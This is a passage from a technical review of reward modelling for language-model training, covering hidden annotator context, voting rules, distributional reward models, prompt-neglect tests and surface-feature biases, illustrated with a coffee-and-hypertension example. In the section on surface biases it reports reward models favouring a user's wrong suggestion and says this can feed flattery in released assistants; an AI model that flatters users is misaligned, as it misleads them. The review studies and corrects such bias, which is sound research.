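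Uneven attention has a similar effect, even if no annotator intends it. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), when annotators examine some pairs more carefully than others, the fitted scores can reverse the ranking they would give on reflection. Equal inattention to every pair doesn't change the ranking, because it only shrinks the gaps between scores. But if inattentive annotators all fall back on the same habit, such as preferring a familiar format, a set of scores may fit their choices perfectly and still rank some pairs wrongly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the scores reflect considered judgements.

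Most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, so training a real reward model doesn't literally involve computing a Borda count for the coffee question. Other answers probably affect the score through generalisation. A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so comparisons of clear and unclear warnings on other medical questions affect how highly it scores a warning about coffee. Sharing parameters also creates errors that Borda count would not. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when a score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can rank an answer above one that every annotator preferred to it. The theorem is best read as describing the target of training, and a trained network may end up some distance from that target.

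### When the score matches the average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case in which the fitted order agrees with expected utility. An answer's utility in a particular context can differ from its average utility. If these differences follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next, the fitted score ranks the answers correctly, given a mild condition that rules out odd distributions. Slips of attention and small differences in taste might come close to this. A developer can therefore ignore hidden context if it only adds the same kind of noise to every answer.

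The coffee answers fail the condition badly. A's utility is never more than 0.7 from its average, while B's is 7 above its average for some people and 3 below it for the rest. The two utilities are also not independent, because the people who benefit from B are exactly those who get nothing from A. Any answer that a minority badly needs and most people find useless will break the condition in this way, so the reassuring case excludes the requests for which context matters most.

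A better algorithm cannot fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that works from comparisons alone, there is some population for which it ranks expected utilities in the wrong order. Their proof uses two answers, the first worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the second answer is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so it is better on average by 1. In another population, the second answer is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so it is worse on average by 1. Half of each population prefers each answer, so the comparisons look the same, and any method that uses only comparisons must return the same scores for both populations and be wrong about one. The coffee example has the same ambiguity. If B were worth 2 to people with hypertension instead of 10, every recorded choice would be the same, but B's expected utility would be 0.6,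 just below A's 0.7.

That proof relies on people who always choose the answer they value more. Noisy choosers reveal a little more, because they waver when the stakes are small. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, gave each user their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a number $\beta$ that sets how decisively people choose. They then asked how much average utility a method could lose in the worst case, even with unlimited users. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than a fraction

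$$\frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-\beta}}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

of the best achievable average when there are many possible answers. At $\beta = 5$, where a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, the fraction is about 39%. For a single Bradley–Terry score, the guarantee they prove is the square of that fraction, about 16%. The worst cases resemble the coffee question, with a small group that cares a great deal about one answer and a large group that mildly prefers the others.

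Those figures do not account for the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its earlier version. With the penalty, the worst case for the standard method deteriorates exponentially as $\beta$ grows. Fitting the score to common pairs may make it less accurate on a rarely compared pair, and the penalty may then largely restrict the assistant to the two answers in that pair. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the assistant to win head-to-head comparisons without reducing them to a score, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. These worst-case results do not establish how much a typical reward model loses.

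Linking several comparisons to the same person would help, but developers can do this only if they keep annotator identities. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify which types of people make up the population and in what proportions. With one comparison each, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is sharply divided. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how often a user must repeat comparisons on a task before the average utilities can be ranked, and notes that such repeats may be hard to obtain even on a platform with many users.

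### Is expected utility the right target?

It is debatable whether a mismatch with expected utility is a fault, as assumed so far. Calculating the average requires putting one person's 10 on the same scale as another person's 1, and there is no agreed way to do so. The average also gives the most influence to whoever feels most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this could be good for low-income students who use a college adviser and need to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme, when most of the adviser's wealthier users would rather not read about it. But they add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

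An average also doesn't reflect how benefits are shared. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The two have equal expected utility, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them also favours the first. Some people defend Borda count on similar grounds, because it tends to favour an answer that most people find acceptable over one that divides them, though critics reply that it rewards bland answers.

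Much of this dispute is about which single answer to give to everyone. In the coffee example, the best single answer by expected utility is B, with an average of 3. An assistant that knew who was asking could give A to the 70% and B to the 30%, for an average of 3.7, and each person would get the answer they prefer. No voting rule can do that, because every voting rule returns one ranking. When the disagreement comes from facts about the user, learning those facts is better than finding a fairer way to combine votes. The choice of voting rule still matters for disagreements about what the assistant should do for everybody, such as which requests it should refuse.

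In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) cites the Borda result as the reason for building a model of humanitarian aid decisions around several sets of priorities, weighted by what is known about the participant. Nowak argues that a single score fitted to judgements from many cultures "could return a rule none of them holds". The model has so far been trained only on simulated judgements.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

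If hidden context can't be recovered from the comparisons, a reward model might at least indicate where it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for this purpose. The model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. The spread is meant to reflect how the answer's utility varies across contexts, rather than a shortage of data, so even with unlimited comparisons it should remain wide for an answer that some people need and others do not.

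In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs an average score $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, which together define a bell curve. When an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $t$. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a random draw from $a$'s curve exceeds a random draw from $b$'s. The model can therefore account for a near-even vote in two ways, by moving the averages together or by widening the curves. A second version, called categorical, drops the bell curve and assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

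Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the influence of hidden context on a whole dataset with a measure borrowed from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

The numerator is how much the average score varies from answer to answer. The denominator is that variation plus the typical spread of scores for a single answer. An $r^2$ of 1 means the text accounts for all the variation in utility, and an $r^2$ of 0.5 means that, under the model, half of it comes from something missing from the input.

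Testing the measure required data in which the hidden context was known. The test used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons record which answer is more helpful and others record which is less harmful. A model trained on both kinds together does not receive the criterion used for each comparison, so the criterion is hidden context.

| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
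|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, $r^2$ was clearly lower for the combined data, so the method detected the mixture without any label for it. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version and from a single criterion in the other. A developer can therefore compare datasets using the same version, but cannot set a general threshold for "too much hidden context".

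The test was also easier than it first appears, because hidden context in ordinary data will often be fainter than the conflict the researchers created. In the original data, the prompt usually indicated which criterion applied, since most harmlessness comparisons began with a request designed to provoke harmful behaviour. Models trained on the combined data learned to apply the criterion that suited the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. This produced a strong, evenly balanced conflict that the prompt could not resolve.

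Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried risk-averse scoring, which rates an answer by the low end of its distribution. It made their reward models less likely to score harmful answers above safe ones, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. The coffee question is a reason not to use it everywhere. The blood pressure warning is the answer with the wide spread, so risk-averse scoring would put A even further ahead than ordinary scoring does.

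### Do the spreads match real disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues found that the original mean-and-variance loss worked poorly on split votes from real annotators. On MultiPref it predicted individual annotators' choices only 53% of the time, against 65–66% for ordinary Bradley–Terry models. Their own version also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant. It treats a gap of less than 0.5 between the two answers' sampled scores as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a significant one. During training, it also assumes that the two scores can rise and fall together, because the same person judges both answers.

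With these changes, the models were as accurate as the ordinary ones, and AUROC, which measures how well a model separates divisive pairs from agreed ones, rose by about 0.16 on MultiPref. A related model, which predicts how annotators will distribute their ratings from 1 to 5, improved by a similar amount on HelpSteer2. These gains raise the detector from chance level to being right slightly less than two-thirds of the time, which is good enough to choose prompts for closer review but too unreliable to act on automatically.

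A more basic objection is that comparisons alone cannot determine the averages and standard deviations, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves. Doubling all of them, for instance, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. It also leaves $r^2$ unchanged, since it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. But annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the data would permit a different rescaling or shift for each prompt, and those changes could alter $r^2$ considerably. A wide spread on one prompt and a narrow one on another may therefore partly reflect which of several equally well-fitting solutions the training happened to reach.

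Fang and colleagues add two rough labels to each answer, recording whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar. They prove that these labels are enough to determine both the mean and the variance. The variance is low if an answer nearly always lands between the bars, and high if it often falls below the low bar and often passes the high one. In their experiments, a mean-and-variance model without the labels performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and adding the labels usually improved it. When trained on MultiPref with labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it chose the better answer 80.4% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench, against 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry (58.2% against 59.3%). Because the labels came from other AI models rather than people, some of the improvement may come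 from those models' ability to recognise good answers, not from a better estimate of disagreement.

A bell curve also can't represent scores that cluster around two separate values. The coffee warning is worth 0 to most people and 10 to the rest, but a bell curve with the same average and spread peaks at 3, which is not its value to anyone. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict distributions with several peaks. On HelpSteer2's individual ratings, it predicted them more often for answers that polarised annotators. Two peaks suggest two groups with different needs, which a single wide curve doesn't show.

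But even a perfectly accurate distribution would show only that context matters, not which context applies. Suppose a model correctly outputs two peaks for the blood pressure warning. The two groups might differ in whether they have hypertension, in age, or in how much caution they like in an answer. The distribution can't be used to separate these explanations or to place the next user in a group. Halpern and colleagues describe a method with the same limitation, which fits a small set of reward models whose combined votes reproduce the split among annotators. Each model may represent a coherent point of view, but the assistant still has to find out whose view to follow.

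The spread is therefore most useful for showing where to collect more information. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with the widest distributions and work out why people might disagree about them. A developer who did this for the coffee warning would probably soon think of blood pressure, and could then add it to what annotators are told or have the assistant ask about it.

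## Testing whether a reward model takes the prompt into account

A reward model may favour answer A, which describes the general benefits of coffee, even when the prompt mentions high blood pressure. High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule this out, because a reward model can often pick the preferred answer without using the prompt.

### Why training permits neglect

We can write any score as a sum of three parts:

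$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

Here $a$ depends only on the prompt, $b$ only on the answer, and $c$ on how the two fit together. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only score gaps between answers to the same prompt, so $a$ cancels out. The term $b$, called the prompt-free reward, does not cancel, and nothing in the loss favours $c$ over $b$.

Training would force the model to use $c$ if the same two answers often appeared under different prompts with different winners, but they rarely do. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the space of possible answers is vastly larger than any dataset, so different records usually contain different pairs. Suppose one record has the hypertension prompt, and answer B, the blood pressure warning, wins. The model can fit this record by learning that warnings suit people with high blood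 pressure, or by learning that warnings are good in general. Both lessons lower the loss on that record, but the second also helps on every other record in which the more cautious answer won.

Length is an even easier shortcut for a model to learn. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred answers in a dataset are the longer ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by picking the longer answer. They also prove that when a surface feature correlates perfectly with real quality, no one can tell from ordinary comparisons which of the two drove people's choices.

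A reward model can reasonably base part of its score on the response alone. A garbled or false answer, for example, should score badly under nearly any prompt. The difficulty in testing is to separate this legitimate part from reward given, regardless of the prompt, for features that only some prompts call for.

### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model, on two of the datasets used to train it. They replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset, kept the two answers, and recalculated the gap between their scores. The gaps still centred on their original values, so for these pairs the model's preference came mostly from the answers.

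To put a number on this, they split each gap into a prompt-free and a prompt-related part. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap between two particular answers under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap is the number $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta(x) - d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting $d$ from the gap under every prompt leaves preferences that favour neither answer on average. The remainder, $\Delta(x) - d$, is the prompt-related gap. The left-hand side falls steadily as $d$ rises, so a computer can find $d$ by repeatedly halving an interval, without training another model. The table gives three invented cases in which all prompts are equally likely.

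| Gaps under the different prompts | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.2, 0, +0.2 |
| +2, −2 | 0 | +2, −2 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 1.08 | −1.08, −1.08, +4.92 |

In the top row, the model prefers the same answer by almost the same margin whatever the prompt. In the middle row, the preference depends entirely on the prompt, as it should for the two coffee answers if one prompt mentions hypertension and the other rules it out. The prompt-free gap equals the ordinary average in both of these rows. In the bottom row it differs from the average of 2, because the logistic function flattens large gaps and so reduces the effect of the one extreme prompt.

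The result also depends on which prompts go into the average. Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely it is to produce the two answers, so a request for Python code would have almost no influence on the coffee pair. Their simple swap test doesn't weight prompts, which makes it harder to interpret. Both coffee answers are useless to someone who wants Python code, so it isn't obvious what gap a good reward model should give between them. A large gap there shows that the score relies on the answers, but not that the model would misrank them for anyone likely to receive them. Passing the test would not prove much either, because a reward model that checked only whether an answer was on topic would change its scores a lot in response to random prompts but could still treat askers with and without hypertension alike.

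The corresponding fix changes which comparisons the model learns from. At each step, Mao and colleagues split a batch of pairs into low and high groups by their prompt-free gap and train only on the low group, which includes pairs whose prompt-free part favours the wrong answer. The other pairs return to the pool, with a limited number of further chances to be selected. If the prompt-free part already favours the right answer, another update on that pair would probably strengthen that prompt-independent preference. If it favours the wrong answer, an update has to weaken that bias or make the model use the prompt more, and either is an improvement.

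On RewardBench, this raised average accuracy from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral-7B, another small open model. These are large gains, but in RewardBench, as in the training data, each pair of answers comes with only one prompt, so a model can still score points without using the prompt. Better accuracy is only indirect evidence of better prompt use. A direct test needs reversal pairs, in which the same two answers appear in different contexts and the context determines which is better.

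Mao and colleagues trained on something close to reversal pairs. For half of the records in a public dataset, they added a copy with a sentence at the end of the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the originally rejected answer the preferred one. A small reward model with ordinary training scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% without the copies. It had mostly learned the length pattern in the copies and applied it to the original prompts too. With the repair, it scored 51.6%.

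This result suggests that varied data may not be enough. The training set contained the same two answers under two prompts, with the preferred answer reversed, yet ordinary training still produced a model dominated by its prompt-free part. The recovery to 51.6% indicates that the original preferences survived, but a general benchmark does not establish that the model learned to follow the length instruction.

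Liu, Xiong and colleagues had earlier tried to repair the data by adding answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one that was not, and two answers written for other prompts are labelled a tie. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15% for a model built on Google's Gemma-2-9B. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Both methods easily supply the variation in prompts that ordinary data lack, but they mainly teach relevance to a topic. A reward model can learn from them that an answer about coffee beats one about Python when the question is about coffee, without learning to prefer the blood pressure warning for one asker and the general benefits for another.

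### Removing the context

Another way to test for neglect is to delete the context and count how many comparisons the reward model still gets right. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then deleted more and more of the text before the answer, starting from the beginning of the conversation.

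| Share of context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut and often relied mainly on the answer. The order of deletion weakens that inference. Their test deletes the end of the conversation last, and they found that the text needed to judge an answer tends to be there. A tenth of a 300-word conversation is 30 words, which is often enough to hold the user's entire latest question. The bottom row is stronger evidence for their conclusion, because with 3% of the context left, the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing, which would score 50%.

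Even this may be partly legitimate, because in many harmlessness comparisons a reader can tell which answer is more harmful without seeing the request. To find out how much accuracy a good reward model should lose, researchers would have to show people the same shortened conversations and measure how often they still picked the preferred answer. Dou and colleagues also edited the key part of a few conversations by hand so that a previously good answer no longer fitted, and the scores stayed high. This is a more direct test because it changes exactly the text that matters, but a few cases can't establish how common the problem is.

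Deleting text from the prompt can also mislead, because the answer may reveal what is missing. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models for mathematics that were trained to recognise correct solutions rather than to predict preferences. One of these models chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, its choices were correct 66.5% of the time when it could see the problem and 66.1% when it could not. Without any selection, the figure was 64.4%. The problem statement therefore contributed very little to the choice.

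But the problem statement did affect the score when it was present. Pairing a solution with the wrong problem changed the score more than deleting the problem did, and altering the numbers in the problem changed it most. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers it starts from, so the model can score the solution without the problem and still react to a contradiction. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence that reward models check for consistency instead of understanding the problem. Tests of prompt use should therefore include contradictory context as well as missing context, because only a score that barely changes in both cases is good evidence that the model ignores the prompt.

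Dou and colleagues' repair, AttnRM, acts on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier part of a text when it processes a later part. When they measured attention in their reward model, most of it went to the special markers at the start and end of the text, and each part of the context got only a few per cent. This is weaker evidence of neglect than they suggest, because the five parts of the context together got roughly as much attention as the answer, or more, in every group of layers. They also found that more attention went to the context in comparisons the model judged correctly, though that is only a correlation.

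To train with AttnRM, a developer first has a language model mark the parts of the context that matter for judging the answer. The loss for each comparison then becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(Z_w + Z_l) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(J_w + J_l)$$

$Z_w$ and $Z_l$ are the average strength of attention to the marked text when the model scores the preferred and rejected answers. $J_w$ and $J_l$ measure how unevenly that attention is spread over the words. Without the $J$ terms, the model could satisfy the $Z$ terms by concentrating its attention on a few words that happened to help in training. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term.

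AttnRM raised average accuracy on four test sets unlike the training data from 58.80% to 60.74%. Its effect on assistants was clearer. On a summarisation task, an assistant trained with AttnRM won 62% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, and lost 29%. On helpfulness it won 38% and lost 22%, with the rest tied. The larger gain on summaries makes sense, because nobody can judge a summary without its source. However, the training loss rewards only attention, so a reward model could attend to a sentence about blood pressure and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. All these experiments used one base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

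### Changing only the surface

The tests so far change the context and keep the answers fixed. An experimenter can also keep the prompt fixed and change one superficial feature of an answer, to find out which features the prompt-free reward favours. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each, exaggerating the feature. They then had it rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration and compared the two rewrites, so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair.

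Four open reward models disagreed with the majority of these people on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The human votes are essential to this test because a strong preference for a feature is a problem only where the people who need the answer don't share it. For example, the reward models chose list-formatted answers about 90% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so this preference doesn't indicate a bias.

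The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of the comparisons used to train these models, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The models exaggerated such tendencies. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

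However, the majority vote is an imperfect measure for the same reasons that ordinary comparisons are. In one example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Most people will prefer the plain version, but a physiologist writing for colleagues may not. Because the prompt stays fixed, the test can show that a reward model has a preference most people don't share, but not whether the model would drop that preference if the prompt called for something else.

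In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers so that they did not have to rely on votes. They tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 benchmark. For each school mathematics problem, they compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of about the same length, and then with a correct one padded to almost three times the length. An older model favoured the padded solutions. The makers of several newer models had curated the data to remove a preference for length, but this produced a preference for short solutions that also ignored the prompt, and these models sometimes chose a wrong short solution over a correct long one.

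Expressions of doubt had a similar effect. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models, though the correlations were weak, averaging around 0.1. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had already found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on.

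Fein and colleagues found that reward models can also respond to the prompt in the wrong way. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A swap test would count this as sensitivity to the prompt, but a score can change with the context and still be wrong. The same weakness can contribute to flattery in released assistants.

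Researchers have tried several ways to correct reward models' preferences for surface features. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training comparisons in which the preferred answer beat a version of the rejected answer with the unwanted feature exaggerated. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement in vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The models had not been favouring these two features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

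Fein and colleagues corrected finished models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activations over answers with a feature and over answers without it, and used the difference as the direction $p$ for that feature. Before the model computed a score from an activation $h$, they replaced $h$ with $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$, which removes the component along $p$. This reduced the errors due to length and expressed doubt, and changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than 1 point. It did not work for agreement with the user, because it reduced useful agreement along with the harmful kind. The edit also applies to every prompt, so removing the length direction might make the model less sensitive to a user's request for a short answer.

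A third approach, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), gives a comparison less weight when neutralising the surface features of the preferred answer changes the score gap a lot. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The weights have to be recalculated as the model changes. Calculating them only once, before training, reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5%, below ordinary training, because the model had not yet developed the shortcuts that the weights were supposed to detect.

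In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward answers that fit the prompt, whereas the methods above work against unwanted features. The idea is that an answer that addresses a request should contain enough information to work out what the request was. They train a decoder, a small network that takes a numerical representation of an answer and predicts the representation of its prompt. Each of the 20,000 training prompts comes with four answers from different sources. The answers serve the same request but differ in style, so the decoder learns to rely on what they have in common.

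The decoder's squared error, $s(x,y)$, is small when the answer fits the prompt. Lu and colleagues add it to the reward model's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)]\big)$$

If the preferred answer fits the prompt better than the rejected one, the added term is negative, which makes the loss larger, and the reward model learns more from the comparison. If the preferred answer fits worse, the model learns less, since annotators may have chosen it for another reason. The constant $k$ sets the size of the effect.

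The decoder chose an original answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It did no better than guessing when choosing between an answer people had preferred and one they had rejected, so fit with the prompt can supplement human judgements but not replace them. Adding this measure of fit to training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83% for a model built on Gemma-2-9B. Lu and colleagues got a slightly lower 85.93% using the off-topic answers of *RRM*, although *RRM* did better on a smaller model.

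They also tested how the repaired model handled surface features such as length. When choosing between a long and a short version of the same answer, the ordinary reward model split about 75 to 25, while the repaired model split close to even. When choosing between two long answers, one of which drifted slightly off topic, the ordinary model chose the on-topic answer only 50% of the time. The repaired model raised this to 64%, but still chose the drifting answer in more than a third of cases.

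Rewarding fit with the prompt is sometimes a mistake. A refusal can look off topic compared with an answer that complies with a dangerous request. The 9-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy fell from 89.73% to 88.24%, even though Lu and colleagues switched off the term rewarding fit for extreme cases. Its accuracy on ordinary chat also fell, from 96.37% to 94.69%. For the coffee question, the decoder should favour the warning when the prompt mentions blood pressure, because the warning hints at that part of the prompt. But it might favour the warning just as much if the user mentioned the condition in passing and wanted help with a school paragraph on coffee's benefits.

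### Training with and without each comparison

A reward model may appear to use context on its training data when it has only memorised the exceptions. Suppose most people prefer long answers, but one record has a user who chose a single-word answer. The model can learn when single-word answers are appropriate, or it can memorise that record and still score longer answers higher everywhere else. Its accuracy on the training data is the same either way.

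Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training models with and without each comparison. They used about 58,000 comparisons from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment, the two datasets in which people judged answers in their own conversations. For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that each comparison was in the training data of 20 models and not in that of the other 5. A comparison's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models trained on it give to the person's actual choice, minus the average for the other 5.

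If models that trained on the single-word record gave the user's choice an average probability of 0.95 and models that did not train on it gave 0.40, the record's score would be 0.55, and the models would have learned little that helps with similar cases. A score near zero can mean that models predict the choice well whether or not they trained on the record, or that they predict it badly in both cases. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore examined both averages and looked for features of the answers and users that predicted them.

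They report three patterns. Much of what the models memorised was easy comparisons, in which people strongly preferred one answer, although a good model would predict those from general rules and mainly memorise close calls. The models also memorised accidents of how each dataset was made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written the answer. In Community Alignment, an important one was whether the user belonged to a group with less formal education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Finally, the models relied too heavily on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request. They followed these cues on unseen comparisons. Exceptions included very short preferred answers and refusals, and the models got these right mainly when they had trained on them.

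The first pattern may partly reflect how the models were trained. In PRISM, the training loss used the strength of each person's preference, which would encourage the models to fit the strong ones. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use preference strength, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. A scaled-down rerun on a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions, but larger reward models may still behave differently. The score for any one comparison is also noisy because only five models represent the untrained case. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that they found associations and did not establish causes.

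They did not test a fix, but they recommend evaluating reward models on user groups and answer-writing models that were absent from training. This would prevent a reward model from appearing to judge well just because it had memorised a house style. They also suggest redesigning the loss so that models memorise close comparisons instead of easy ones.

Neither change would help with every exception, because a high memorisation score has two possible explanations. The model may have failed to use a reason given in the prompt, or the reason for the unusual choice may have been hidden context, in which case the model could fit the record only by memorising it. When a PRISM participant preferred a one-word reply, the prompt may have asked for brevity or the person may have been in a hurry, and the choice between two answers does not show which.

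## Asking people for more than a choice between two answers

A choice between two answers does not show why the person made it, and it shows little about how strongly they feel. Not knowing the strength of a preference can be enough to stop a model from adapting to someone new, as Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) show in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. Their model is given some of a person's past choices and must predict the next one without retraining. In their setting, choices alone were not enough to predict everyone's preferences correctly, but choices combined with response times were.

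### Quick choices and slow ones

Sun and colleagues assume that a known list of features describes each answer and that each person has their own weights for those features. A person's score for an answer is the weighted sum of its features, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They train a one-layer simplification of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. For each of the person's past comparisons, it receives the difference in features between the two answers, $\phi$, and the choice, $z$, which is +1 or −1. It averages $z\phi$ over these comparisons, then multiplies the average by a fixed matrix, learned in training, to estimate the person's weights.

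The average levels off as preferences get stronger. Someone who mildly prefers short answers picks them somewhat more than half the time, and someone who strongly prefers them picks them nearly always. If the strong preference doubles, the choices hardly change. One fixed matrix cannot undo this flattening for everyone, so for some people the predictions stay wrong however many choices the model is given.

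Response times help because people usually decide faster when they care more. Sun and colleagues use a standard model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. The evidence drifts towards the better answer at a rate equal to the score gap $d$. The average choice and the average time $t$ are then

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh\left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{1}{2d}\tanh\left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

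The tanh function causes the flattening, and dividing the choice by the decision time cancels it. For example, when the gap grows from 3 to 6, the better answer's chance of winning rises only from 95% to 99.8%, but the average decision time falls by about 45%. In the coffee example, people with hypertension made the same choices whether the blood pressure warning was worth 2 or 10 to them, but one could tell the two cases apart by their response times.

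The theorem covers only the one-layer model, although the paper's introduction describes adaptation from choices alone as impossible even for expressive transformers. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover a person's weights from enough of their choices. The choices therefore contain the information, and the proof shows only that one quick way of extracting it fails.

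The experiments suggest that the difficulty extends beyond the simplified model. GPT-2, a small language model, correctly predicted 69.4% of simulated choices by people unlike those in its training data, and 87.5% when it also had response times. For familiar kinds of people, adding response times lowered its accuracy slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also used recorded food choices by 42 people. Adding response times raised accuracy on an unfamiliar group from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 past choices to learn from, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with only 4.

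Recording response times requires no extra work from annotators, but the times would be hard to interpret for chat answers because long answers take longer to read and annotators get interrupted. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be difficult to collect. Their method also averages the times of several people with the same preferences, so the developer must already know which people share preferences. And a fast choice of the blood pressure warning shows that somebody cares about it, but doesn't show whether they have hypertension.

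### Ratings and marked passages

Developers can learn more about why annotators prefer an answer by asking them to rate its qualities separately. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how several projects from 2023 onwards, including the fine-grained feedback of Wu and others, added judgements of qualities such as factual correctness and coherence to the overall preference. These ratings separate what an answer is like from how much each quality matters. Annotators who disagree about which coffee answer is better might still agree that A is more direct and B covers the risks better. A reward model can learn to predict each rating, and the developer can then weight the ratings to suit the product, giving coverage of risks more weight for a heart clinic than for a coffee roaster.

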